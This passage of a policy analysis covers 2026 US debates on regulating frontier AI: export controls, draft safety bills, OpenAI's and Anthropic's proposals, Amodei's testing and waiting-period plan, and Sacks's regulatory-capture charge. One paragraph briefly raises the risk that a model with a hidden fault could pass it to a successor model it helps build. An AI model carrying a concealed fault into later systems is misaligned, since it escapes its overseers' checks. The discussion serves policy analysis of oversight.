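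Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that foreign unease would change Trump's mind. He expected Chinese models to become an attractive back-up for some uses, but thought no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. Allies' shortage of both also limits what they can do about their dependence. A government can ask its agencies to test a second model within weeks, but building the data centres and chip factories that the European plan calls for takes years.

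There is little sign so far that foreign customers changed what they bought. By early December no government or large company appears to have announced that it had dropped an American model because of the June order, and no published sales figures show a shift away from American models. The controls lasted only eighteen days, and organisations often buy software on contracts of a year or more, so any effect might not show until renewal. A company that added a Chinese or European back-up would also have no reason to announce it. The best early evidence of a shift would be new contracts that require a supplier from a second country.

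### Proposals for a law

The five senators wanted Congress to write a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" for evaluating frontier models. By late June, a House Republican had already introduced a narrower bill that would require AI companies to report serious safety incidents, according to PYMNTS. Such a law would give the Super Intelligence Force's later reporting mandate the legal basis it seems to lack. Axios also mentioned a bipartisan AI safety bill in the House, but described Congress as "frozen on AI" with the November elections approaching.

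OpenAI asked for a single national system in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced models. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes strengthening CAISI for this purpose and building on the similar safety laws that some states have already passed. Executive Order 14409 instead gave the main decision to the NSA. OpenAI would benefit from dealing with an agency it has worked with since 2024 and from following one set of rules instead of several. These aims are also reasonable for the public, since a state government would struggle to test a model for dangerous hacking skills on its own.

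On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft relied on outside evaluators but did not require them to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

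In the dispute over Fable 5, the court test would have required Lutnick to persuade a judge on 12 June that Amazon's bypass threatened an imminent catastrophe. He would almost certainly have failed on the public evidence, because other models could find the same software flaws. The test would therefore have protected Anthropic's customers from a shutdown that was probably unjustified.

It could also protect a dangerous model. Testers may be able to show that a model could help someone attack a power grid, but they can rarely show that anyone is about to do it. By the time the risk is plainly imminent, thousands of people may already have access to the model. Unlicensed evaluators would raise the same worry about leniency as the auditors in the September accord. The safety advocates' criticism of the draft is convincing on both points.

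Dario Amodei asked for much more in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. Under his plan, the government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. AI does a growing share of the labs' research, so a model with a hidden fault could pass it on to its successor, and the wait would give people time to look for it. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

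Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had been making that charge against Anthropic for more than a year. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that in August he repeated it on his podcast, where the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's remark was secondhand, so it is weak evidence of Amodei's intentions.

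The charge has some substance. A company as large as Anthropic can pay for risk assessments and accommodate resident evaluators, while a startup training its first frontier model may struggle to do either. But the waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company trying to shut out competitors would be unlikely to volunteer to wait two or three months between its own models.

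Sacks's suspicion fits the October draft better, because a high bar for government action and an override of state laws would both have benefited Anthropic directly. Such a bill can be both weak and a case of regulatory capture, since a large company may gain more from mild federal rules that replace stricter state ones than from no federal rules.

A better process alone would not end case-by-case intervention under any of these proposals. Executive Order 14409 left agencies' other powers intact, and Lutnick used one of them ten days later. If Congress passed a testing law without limiting those powers, a future Commerce Secretary could still send a company an "is informed" letter after its model had passed every test. To prevent that, Congress would have to specify when officials may use export controls against a model that people reach online, and how quickly a company can challenge those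 controls.
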